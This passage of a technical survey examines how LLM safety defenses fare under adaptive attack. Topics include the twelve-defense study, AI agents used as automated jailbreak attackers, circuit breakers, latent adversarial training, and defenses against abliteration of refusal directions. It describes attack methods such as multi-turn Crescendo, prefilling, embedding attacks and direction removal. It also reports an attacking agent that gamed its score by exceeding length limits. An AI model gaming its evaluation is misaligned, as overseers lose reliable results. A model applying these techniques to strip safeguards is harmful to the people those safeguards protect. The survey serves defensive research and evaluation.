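When attacks stop succeeding after an edit, the tester has to work out why. The edit may have blocked the behavior, the attacker's search may have stalled, or the model may be too damaged to answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the protective part of a defense while leaving its other changes in place. If attacks still fail, one of those other changes is probably interfering with them. They also suggest examining any individual example on which a weak attack succeeds and a strong one fails.

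The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may also be wrong. Large tests produce more replies than people can read, so testers usually have another model decide which ones count as harmful. That model is also a neural network, and an attack can fool it instead of the defense. Nasr and colleagues met a related problem when testing StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. They rewarded an attacking model for getting its target to print a chosen phrase, and it learned to repeat text many times because language models tend to echo repetition. This earned high scores but gave no evidence about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases. Even AgentDojo's automatic check of whether a model has carried out the attacker's task had errors that human judges had to correct.

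Using several judges helps with some of these errors. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, made hundreds of thousands of jailbreak attempts on those two models and had three other models vote on every apparent success. Most of the successes the vote confirmed came from adaptive attacks that revised their prompts, while fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked. The vote removes false alarms, but it can't find successes that the first judge missed. To estimate how many were missed, a tester has to read a random sample of the apparent failures.

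An edit that makes a model answer dangerous requests with gibberish will get a good score by accident, because a judge looking for harmful content will mark every reply as safe. An edit that makes the model refuse too many requests can get the same score, so the tester also has to measure how much ordinary work the model can no longer do.

These losses can be large. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defense, but only 39 percent with either PIGuard or a filter from Protect AI. Ma and colleagues found that a defense called DRIFT cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score on ordinary tasks from 70.2 to 45.6 percent. The fixed attack succeeded against that model only 0.3 percent of the time without a defense, so DRIFT could reduce the attack's success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

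A defense's usefulness can also change during an attack. *APEX* reports that StackOne, a rival defense, rejected more of the agent's actions under adaptive attack, both harmful and harmless. Its low attack success rate came largely from these extra rejections. For any defense that rejects inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how ordinary accuracy falls as the defense becomes stricter, because results at a single setting can hide a poor tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

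### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the broadest test of this kind on language models. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. For most of these defenses, the previously reported attack success rates were near zero.

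All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable on text, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, and used them on only one defense.
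- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, without training it.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The automated attacks gave these results for eleven of the defenses:

| Defense | How it tries to protect the model | Result of the adaptive attack |
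|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% success |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 96 to 98% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Success in every case tried |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% success |
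| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | About 90% success or more |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 95% success |

The search attack's success rate varied greatly with the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 47 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the defense. It succeeded 75 percent of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, so several of the defenses added little or no protection. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates.

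As a group, people did better than the automated search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison favors the people, because it counts the whole crowd as one attacker and gives the search a single run of up to 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. A contest is therefore a stronger test than one automated run, but the result doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

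The study also does not show that every defense must fail. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack could not have changed the plan in most of the tasks. Ma and colleagues found that two defenses that track where information came from, CaMeL and ROPE, resisted reworded attacks as long as their rules were correct. Such systems limit what a model can do instead of trying to make it recognize an attack, though this gave CaMeL some of the largest performance losses on ordinary tasks.

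Only one of the twelve defenses, circuit breakers, trains on the model's internal states, and none edits a located mechanism, so the study is more useful for deciding how to test internal edits than for judging how well they work. Its main lesson for designers of such edits is that a near-zero attack success rate in a defense's original paper predicted very little about the rate in later tests.

### AI agents as adaptive attackers

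In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defenses they studied. An expert had to read each defense's code, form a hypothesis about its weakness and build an attack. Experts were scarce, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. A designer could plausibly say that a full adaptive test took too much work, or that few real attackers would make the effort.

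Much of that work was ordinary programming. The team that broke the 2018 image defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do the whole job. They gave agents the code of 51 image defenses from real research projects and 24 simplified versions from a training course, and asked for altered images that would fool each defense. An attack succeeded if it cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

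The best agent on the real defenses broke 11 of the 51 (21 percent), and the best on the exercises broke 75 percent. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. The agents mostly failed at the programming. The best one on the real defenses got 31 of them into a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

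In July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the real ones. Several generations of stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

*Claudini* (2026) instead had agents invent general attack programs. The agents started with more than 30 published methods, then wrote, tested and revised new versions without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. The best new program got past it on 80 percent of 40 harmful requests the agents had not practiced on, compared with 48 percent for the best existing method. The agents developed another program on unrelated models and an unrelated task, then used it against the largest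 version of Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had also broken. It succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method after automated tuning.

Most of these improvements came from combining known ideas, and agents that started with a single basic method instead of the full collection did much worse. Known techniques can still break defenses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with the thirteen they studied. *AutoRISE* (2026) let an agent rewrite its entire attack program and found that each increase in the agent's freedom led to new kinds of attack. The resulting strategies worked on five model families.

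Agents used as attackers may also cheat, as one did late in a *Claudini* run. After running out of real improvements, it began using longer attack text than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random settings. Its practice score improved sharply, but the tricks didn't help on new targets. Anyone who uses agents this way should therefore check that the attacks stay within the threat model and test them on examples the agents haven't seen.

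The newest results suggest that the strength of the attacking model matters a great deal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents share notes while searching for text that would make a model take an action its user hadn't requested. The actions were harmless, so a model couldn't pass just by recognizing danger. Agents built on three weaker Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320. By the doubling test, the attack had not leveled off.

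The attack became even stronger when the agents could learn from earlier successes. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target resisted in 35 percent of scenarios if the agents began each one without saved strategies, but in only 5 percent if they could save what had worked in one scenario and use it in the next. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini models' usual safety filters, so these figures are for the models alone. By contrast, attacks from a large human contest now succeed less than 1 percent of the time when reused on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A defense that stops these older human attacks may therefore still fail against current attack agents.

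The argument from expert time is now weak for any defense that an agent can run and score. An outsider with the code or the weights can leave an agent working on it for far less than an expert would charge, and so can the developer before release. The argument still has some force when the attacker must send every attempt to a live service that detects and blocks suspicious accounts. *Claudini* proposes that surviving an attack designed by agents should be the minimum for any claim of robustness. That seems right as a minimum, but an agent can fail for all the reasons a human tester can. A developer who reports that an edit survived should state which model ran the attack and how many attempts it made, because the same edit may fail against the next model.

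## Do circuit breakers and latent adversarial training withstand stronger attacks?

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, both published in 2024, train a model on its internal states. Their designers hoped to stop unforeseen attacks, and both methods did very well in their first tests. Other researchers have since attacked them using better search methods and skilled human attackers.

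### How circuit breakers work

Developers usually make a chat model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that this leaves the model's ability to write harmful text intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use it. They wanted to disrupt the activations that occur while the model writes something harmful. They reasoned that a model has to represent bomb-making instructions internally in order to write them, regardless of how an attacker elicits them. If training breaks that representation, the kind of attack shouldn't matter, and the defender can train on examples of harmful outputs without collecting examples of attacks.

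The method uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and replies, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that has no safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, would refuse most of these requests, so its activations might represent a refusal instead of the harmful content. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues included harmful replies without the requests. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

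Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let h be an activation in the frozen copy, and h′ the activation at the same layer and token in the model under training. On harmful text, training tries to reduce

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose h is (3, 1). At the start h′ is also (3, 1), so the loss is 1. If training moves h′ to (2, 2), the loss falls to 8 ÷ (3.16 × 2.83) = 0.89. At either (−1, 3) or (1, −3), the dot product is 0, and so is the loss. The loss pushes the activation out of its old direction without specifying a new one, which is probably why the defended model often produces gibberish instead of a refusal.

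On the retain set, training tries to keep the activations where they were:

retain loss = |h − h′|

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two. At first all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the weights are equal. Training takes only 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Despite their name, circuit breakers change much of the model rather than an isolated circuit. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3's 32 layers and trained small matrices added to every weight matrix up to layer 20. Attacks on circuit breakers therefore test the robustness of a broad edit rather than a precise one.

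### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. These are some of the attack success rates for Llama-3:

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no attack | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Gradient search for text to add to the request | 44.5% | 2.5% |
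| Attacker writes the start of the model's reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker replaces input text with arbitrary vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Attacker shifts the activations directly | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average over all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

On Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 76.7 to 9.8 percent. A version of Mistral adversarially trained against one gradient attack averaged 31.7 percent. It resisted that attack slightly better than the circuit-breaker version but did much worse against most of the others. Circuit breakers lowered both models' scores on general ability tests by less than 1 percent.

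None of these attacks was designed around the rerouting loss, and Zou and colleagues had used static attacks to help choose their training settings. Protection also depended on the harms in the training set. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories, such as cybercrime, each model was best at resisting requests in its own category, so a defender using this method still has to anticipate the kinds of harm, though not the specific attacks.

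Circuit breakers make models refuse more harmless requests, though the size of the increase depends on the prompts used to measure it. On ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and saw refusals rise from 4 to 38.5 percent. In one example they discuss, the defended model refused to help a person who was struggling to breathe with Covid and wanted to get treatment "without breaking the law". Over-refusal may account for part of the low attack success rates.

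### Attacks on the input vectors

Before the first layer, a model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A text prompt can supply only the embeddings of real tokens. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker runs the model and feeds it any vectors, including ones that match no text. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded 15.7 percent of the time on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama-3.

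Such low rates were suspicious, because an attack with no limit on the input should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the search was weak and made three simple changes. Using a different update rule and starting the search from meaningful text raised the success rates to 57.2 and 51.7 percent. Checking 20 replies per request as well raised both to 100 percent. Part of that last increase comes from counting a request as broken if any of its replies was harmful, as an attacker would.

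People who use a hosted model through a chat window can't supply their own embeddings, and Schwinn and Geisler call embedding access unrealistically strong for judging proprietary models. Anyone with a model's weights has this access and could also edit the weights. The attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show which of two models is safer. It is still a useful check because it exposed a weak search in the original test and showed that the model with circuit breakers could still produce harmful text, although Zou and colleagues had described their method as removing that ability.

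### Attacks that use only text

Thompson and Sklar soon reported that text alone could easily break the defense. With white-box access, they searched for a prompt that would push the model's activations, which the defense relies on, toward those of a more harmful version of the model.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested how much an attack's success depends on the score it optimizes. The usual gradient attack searches for text that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a fixed, agreeable sentence. This works poorly against circuit breakers, which can interrupt a reply after it has begun. Geisler and colleagues instead sampled several replies during the search, had another model judge how harmful each one was, and favored prompts that made the more harmful replies more likely. With the rest of the attack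 unchanged, the success rate on Llama-3 with circuit breakers rose from 2 to 50 percent.

Nasr and colleagues went further, using an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning that succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried. They classed circuit breakers among defenses that train on existing attacks, and argued that such training fails because it doesn't generalize to new ones. That explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful replies, and their central claim was that the defense would work regardless of the attack.

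*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined Crescendo, an attack that starts a conversation with innocent questions and gradually leads the model toward a harmful answer. An automated version made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 54.2 percent of the time against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, and only slightly more often against the original Llama-3.

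To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from layer 20 of the defended model, one of the two layers where Zou and colleagues had applied the rerouting loss. It could tell harmful from harmless replies to single messages with 99.9 percent accuracy. They then applied it to the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations. With the full conversation as context, the classifier labeled most of the words in these replies harmless. When they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the activations for the same words moved toward the harmful group. The classifier's results hardly changed when they put the whole conversation into one message, so the content of the earlier text mattered, not its division into turns.

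Five conversations are a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Still, the finding contradicts the assumption that harmful text produces the same internal state whatever the attack. The activations for a sentence depend on everything before it, and an attacker controls much of that. Zou and colleagues also tried an alternative to rerouting, a classifier that reads the activations and stops the reply if they look harmful. On five of their tests, the best classifier held the average attack success rate on Llama-3 to 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for rerouting, but they pointed out that the attacker didn't know about the classifier. Given the Crescendo finding, a classifier like this would probably miss many of that attack's replies too.

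### Do these defenses raise the attacker's costs?

A defense can be worth having even if a determined attacker can break it. One commenter in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* said it would be a very strong result if circuit breakers made a standard gradient attack need four times as many runs per success. Nasr and colleagues didn't study how hard each defense was to break, so the 100 percent they reported doesn't rule out this benefit.

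*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how much effort an attack takes. The researchers hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, and gave them only a chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and another model agreed that the reply was harmful. The study tested four defenses, all on versions of Llama-3-8B. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other controls on the activations, while DeRTa trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply.

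| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers | Average time per success | Rough time per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 min | 42 min |
| Cygnet | 0% in its designers' tests | 70.4% | 16.5 min | 29 min |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 min | 27 min |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 min | 17 min |

The published average times leave out the time spent on requests that nobody managed to break. The last column adds 30 minutes for each of these. For circuit breakers, the calculation is

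(0.517 × 13.9 + 0.483 × 30) ÷ 0.517 ≈ 42 minutes

This figure is probably too low, because several people may have tried the same request. The comparison between defenses is also rough, since the red-teamers varied in skill, but it suggests that circuit breakers took people more than twice as long to beat as DeRTa. Getting a harmful answer still took less than an hour of work, and an attacker who wants only one or two answers can easily spend that long.

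Li and colleagues' red-teamers didn't attack the original Llama-3, so the table can't show how much time each defense added. The red-teamers' comments give only hints. One thought latent adversarial training made Llama-3 only marginally harder to break, while another found it harder than most models they had worked with. Several complained that the model with circuit breakers produced gibberish at certain words, which forced them to restart the conversation or go back to an earlier point. This slowed them down, but one warned that it would also frustrate people with legitimate medical questions.

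Bullwinkel and colleagues did test the original model, and circuit breakers made little difference to their attack. The extra effort that circuit breakers demand of an attacker seems to depend heavily on the attack. It is large for generic automated attacks that use a single message and small for an automated attack that builds up its request over a conversation. More than 90 percent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests also took more than one turn.

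### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training adapts the adversarial training used for image classifiers, with an attacker that changes the model's activations. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training example has a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. Let h be the activations for the request, δ a shift added to them, and θ the model's weights. Training alternates between two loops:

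inner loop: choose δ to minimize error(θ; h + δ, harmful reply), with |δ| ≤ ε

outer loop: choose θ to minimize error(θ; h + δ, refusal)

The inner loop finds the shift that makes the model most likely to give the harmful reply. The outer loop then trains the model to refuse despite that shift. In earlier versions, the shift only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these versions worked about as well as their targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

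In one study, latent adversarial training shifted the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers, only at the tokens of the request, and was combined with refusal training and a similar attack on the embeddings. On Llama-3, the attack success rate fell from 19.7 to 0.9 percent for the standard gradient attack, and from 48.8 to 6.8 percent when the attacker wrote the start of the reply. Refusal training alone had already reduced these rates to 3.9 and 13.5 percent, so the internal attacks account for only part of the gain. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. On Llama-2, the method matched or beat adversarial training with text attacks on nearly every measure, using less than 1/700 as many passes through the model.

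The method also helped against backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model to switch on harmful behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with known backdoors without showing them the triggers. Ordinary safety training left most of the backdoors largely in place, while adding latent attacks greatly weakened all five. This is good evidence that the method can protect against inputs the defender has never seen. But the triggers were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test attackers who adapt to the training.

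The effect of latent adversarial training depends heavily on ε, the largest shift the inner loop may make. Suppose a model refuses whenever the strength of its refusal direction is above 2, and a harmful request produces a strength of 5. With ε = 2, the worst shift lowers the strength to 3 and the model still refuses, so training has little to correct. With ε = 4, the shift can lower the strength to 1, so the model has to learn another way to recognize the request. If ε is very large, the shift could erase everything that distinguishes the request from a harmless one, and the model could learn to refuse both.

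Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the limit for each experiment and found that the choice of layers, shift size and training data strongly affected the results. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. More fundamentally, the limit has no clear connection to what an attacker can do with text. A long conversation might move the activations further than ε allows, or change them at layers and tokens that the inner loop did not perturb.

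Sheshadri and colleagues' main test used six general-purpose attacks, none adapted to the defense. They also tried to break the model by hand and found that a request presented as a history question could get through. Latent adversarial training didn't make the model robust to human attackers in Li and colleagues' tests either. People who adapted their wording succeeded on 75.4 percent of requests, while six automated attacks together succeeded on only 10.0 percent.

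### Later methods

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, by Yousefpour and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, that use modified circuit breaker losses. An attacker trained on the defended model succeeded 37.0 percent of the time against activation consistency training, a method from 2026. The success rate first reported for circuit breakers was lower, at 3.8 percent, but those attacks weren't adapted to the defense. The trained attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against circuit breakers succeeded every time, but on different requests, so comparing that result with the 37.0 percent doesn't show which method is stronger.

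## Can refusal be made hard to remove from open weights?

Researchers designed circuit breakers and latent adversarial training mainly to resist adversarial prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can more simply edit them so that the model stops refusing. The developer can't recall or patch those copies, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release. Some defenses try to keep the model refusing after an attacker has removed part of the refusal mechanism, while others try to stop the attacker from finding that mechanism.

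### One direction or several?

The attack comes from the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They tested 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters.

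Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested 200 harmful requests on several small models. Removing the refusal direction raised the attack success rate from 2.5 to 92 percent on Llama-3-8B, and from 1.5 to 60 percent on Google's Gemma-2-9B.

Removing refusal also takes little compute. Practitioners have automated the weight-edit version, which they call abliteration. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), which presents one of the defenses below, reports that a search for a good edit takes minutes on a single GPU and involves no training. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have made more than 5,000 altered models with one such tool.

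Attackers who can only send text can also weaken this refusal direction. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak, and all six weakened it, by as much as 83 percent. One of them succeeded 82 percent of the time against a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training. When they restored the direction while the model was replying, the success rate fell to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80 percent. At least for that model and that attack, the jailbreak worked by suppressing the refusal direction.

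Later studies found that refusal isn't confined to one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several independent directions can each control it. Joad and colleagues found in 2026 that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them changed the model's overall rate of refusal in nearly the same way. Coalson and Hong point out that the remaining directions don't keep a model refusing after an attacker removes one, since removing a single direction was enough to produce the 92 percent. The extra directions also give the attacker more targets. Brugere and colleagues cite an attack that removes a set of directions at once and defeats circuit breakers, which had withstood the removal of one.

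### Training the model to refuse without the direction

One defense is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT (2025) does this on about half of its harmful training examples, recomputing the direction every few steps because training moves it. DeepRefusal (2025) computes the direction once, before training, and removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also trains the model to refuse even when its reply has already started to comply.

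Both methods alter activations. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains against the weight edit itself. At each training step, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the one whose removal makes harmful text most likely. It removes that direction from the weights of a temporary copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy becomes less likely to write harmful text. A second objective keeps the unedited model giving safe replies.

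ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 percent on Gemma-3-1B and from 99 to 65 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, which is not enough to protect a released model. The tests were strict because Kuo and colleagues computed new directions for the attack, tried many versions of the edit and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version worked. ART also made Gemma-3-1B refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

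Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal by removing the refusal direction, which they found in two ways. The first was the usual difference of averages, which DeepRefusal had been trained against. The second started from that difference and used gradients to search for the direction with the strongest effect on refusal. On Llama-3-8B, removing the averaged direction succeeded 16 percent of the time and removing the optimized one 37.5 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 0 and 22 percent. All four rates were above 90 percent without a defense, so DeepRefusal does provide protection. But testing only the averaged direction would have made that protection look perfect on Gemma-2-2B.

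Coalson and Hong don't explicitly say that they recomputed both directions on each defended model. If they reused directions from the undefended models, the attack was weaker than it should have been and the defenses look more robust than they are.

Other researchers have had less success with ReFAT. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description, and their version allowed more harm on average than having no defense. This poor result may be due as much to the lack of official code as to the method itself.

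### Spreading refusal out

If a model collapses because it depends on one direction, training could give it others that work on their own. Coalson and Hong borrow the term "fail-closed" from systems that deny access when a part breaks. Their method runs for ten rounds. In each round, they use gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while removing every direction on the list:

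h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is an activation and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. The formula removes all of these directions at once, using the same projection that removes a single one. Since the model can't use any of them, it has to learn another way to refuse. On harmless requests, nothing is removed, and training keeps the model's answers close to the original ones.

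Removing the whole list during training was essential. Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama-3-8B that removed only the newest direction in each round. This version still acquired several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing all ten together raised the attack success rate from 0 to 97 percent. In the model trained with the full method, removing all ten raised it to only 1 percent.

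That result covers directions the defender already knew about. Against a direction found by averaging, the full method kept the attack success rate at or below 1.5 percent on all four models tested. The optimized direction did no better on three of them but succeeded 17 percent of the time on Llama-3-8B, less than half the rate against DeepRefusal on the same model. The optimized direction is also a better test than most of these defenses have faced.

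It is unclear how the model refuses without the ten directions. The last five directions that Coalson and Hong found in Llama-3-8B were barely active on harmful requests, and they suspect that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't detect. If so, the defense may depend partly on the attacker using the same kind of search as the defender.

The method also resisted text jailbreaks. Across five models and six jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 1.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.1 percent for latent adversarial training and 3.3 percent for DeepRefusal. The difference from latent adversarial training could be due to chance, but the fail-closed models answered more harmless requests, an average of 88.5 percent compared with 77.6 percent for latent adversarial training. Three of the six jailbreaks were optimized against each defended model,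 but none was designed around the defense. Someone with the weights can attack much more easily by writing the start of the model's reply. Under this attack, the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B complied at least 83 percent of the time.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, apply the same idea to neurons. Some attacks on open weights locate the neurons that matter most for refusal and switch them off. Distributed safety alignment (DSA), the defense that Xie and colleagues propose, begins by finding these neurons itself. For each neuron, it estimates how much the model's error on a refusal would rise if the neuron's activation a went to zero:

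estimated rise in error = −a × (slope of the error with respect to a)

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a slope of −0.3, switching it off should raise the error by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. DSA normally trains the model to refuse with the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons and a random 15 percent of the others switched off. The random selection changes throughout training and is meant to keep refusal from becoming dependent on a new small group of neurons. After training, all the neurons are switched back on.

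The most aggressive neuron attack on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful requests without DSA and on 9 with it. Xie and colleagues also removed the most important refusal neurons from the defended model, then repeated the process on the remaining neurons, but the model still refused. Much of the improvement came from ordinary training, however. Refusal training on the same data with only one kind of disturbance, or neither, reduced successes to between 21 and 38.

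DSA gave little protection against removing the refusal direction, an attack that succeeded on 299 of the 313 requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 289 against the DSA version. This may be because spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't help if they all write to the same direction. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the residual stream along the refusal direction. Switching it off removes the whole signal. If three neurons each add 1 instead, switching one off leaves 2. But an attacker who removes the direction itself removes all 3 in either case.

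On LLaMA-3.2-3B, DSA did reduce the number of requests on which direction removal succeeded, from 133 to 17. Xie and colleagues don't explain why the two models differ so much. A developer using DSA would have to test direction removal on each model.

### Planting a false signal

Three defenses from 2026 try to make an attacker measure the wrong direction and therefore edit the wrong thing. One, refusal aliases (AMRA), replaces the activations that represent refusal with randomly chosen stand-ins and adjusts the later parts of the model that read them so that those parts still respond correctly. Another, decoy direction optimization (DDO), makes some MLP neurons produce a strong signal unrelated to refusal, in the hope that the attacker will remove this decoy and leave the real mechanism alone. DDO appeared in September 2026, too late for Brugere and colleagues to include it in their comparison.

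*Bait-and-Recover* adds small sets of weights to pairs of neighboring layers. The weights in the first layer (the bait) distort the activations that the attacker measures, and those in the next layer (the repair) undo the distortion so the rest of the model works normally. Suppose the activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones by (3, 0) on average, so the refusal direction lies along the first coordinate. On harmful requests, the bait adds (−3, 2). The attacker now measures a difference of (0, 2) and edits the model so that no layer can write to the second coordinate. In the edited model, the bait adds (−3, 0) and the repair adds (3, 0). The two cancel, leaving the original difference of (3, 0), so the model still refuses.

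The bait and the repair need separate training objectives, because with a shared one, the easiest way to restore the original activations would be to stop distorting them. Training therefore updates the bait's weights only to hide the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the repair's weights only to restore the original activations.

The paper tests the defense with an automated search that makes 200 attempts to find an edit that lowers refusals. Its main results count only edits that leave the model's behavior on harmless prompts almost unchanged. After the most damaging of these edits, undefended models refused 16.25 percent of harmful requests and defended models refused 71.75 percent, averaged over four models. Refusal rates for the defended models ranged from 60 percent for Qwen3-8B to 82 percent for Gemma-3-12B. When the attacker could change behavior on harmless prompts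 more, the average fell to 54 percent for defended models and 3.75 percent for undefended ones. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The defense didn't help in every case. When the search had to preserve ordinary behavior very closely, the defended version of Qwen3-4B ended up refusing 78 percent of harmful requests, while the original still refused 97 percent.

The search measured the refusal direction again on each defended model, but always as a difference of averages, which the bait was trained to distort. *Bait-and-Recover* does not test other ways of estimating the direction. This gap is important because the defense works by deception. The model must still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests somewhere in order to refuse, and an attacker who knows about the bait has good reason to look for that representation elsewhere.

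### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues developed at JPMorgan, removes the attacker's signal without planting a false one. The attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing average activations, so INSEP trains the model until harmful and harmless requests have nearly the same strength along that direction. It measures the remaining difference as

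separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance)

The averages and variances describe the activations' strength along the refusal direction. Dividing by the variances prevents the trivial solution of shrinking all the activations. If they all became ten times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction would both shrink by a factor of 100, and the separability would stay the same.

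In the original Llama-3.2-1B, the two averages were 2.13 apart at one middle layer, with a standard deviation of 0.39 in each group. The separability was therefore about

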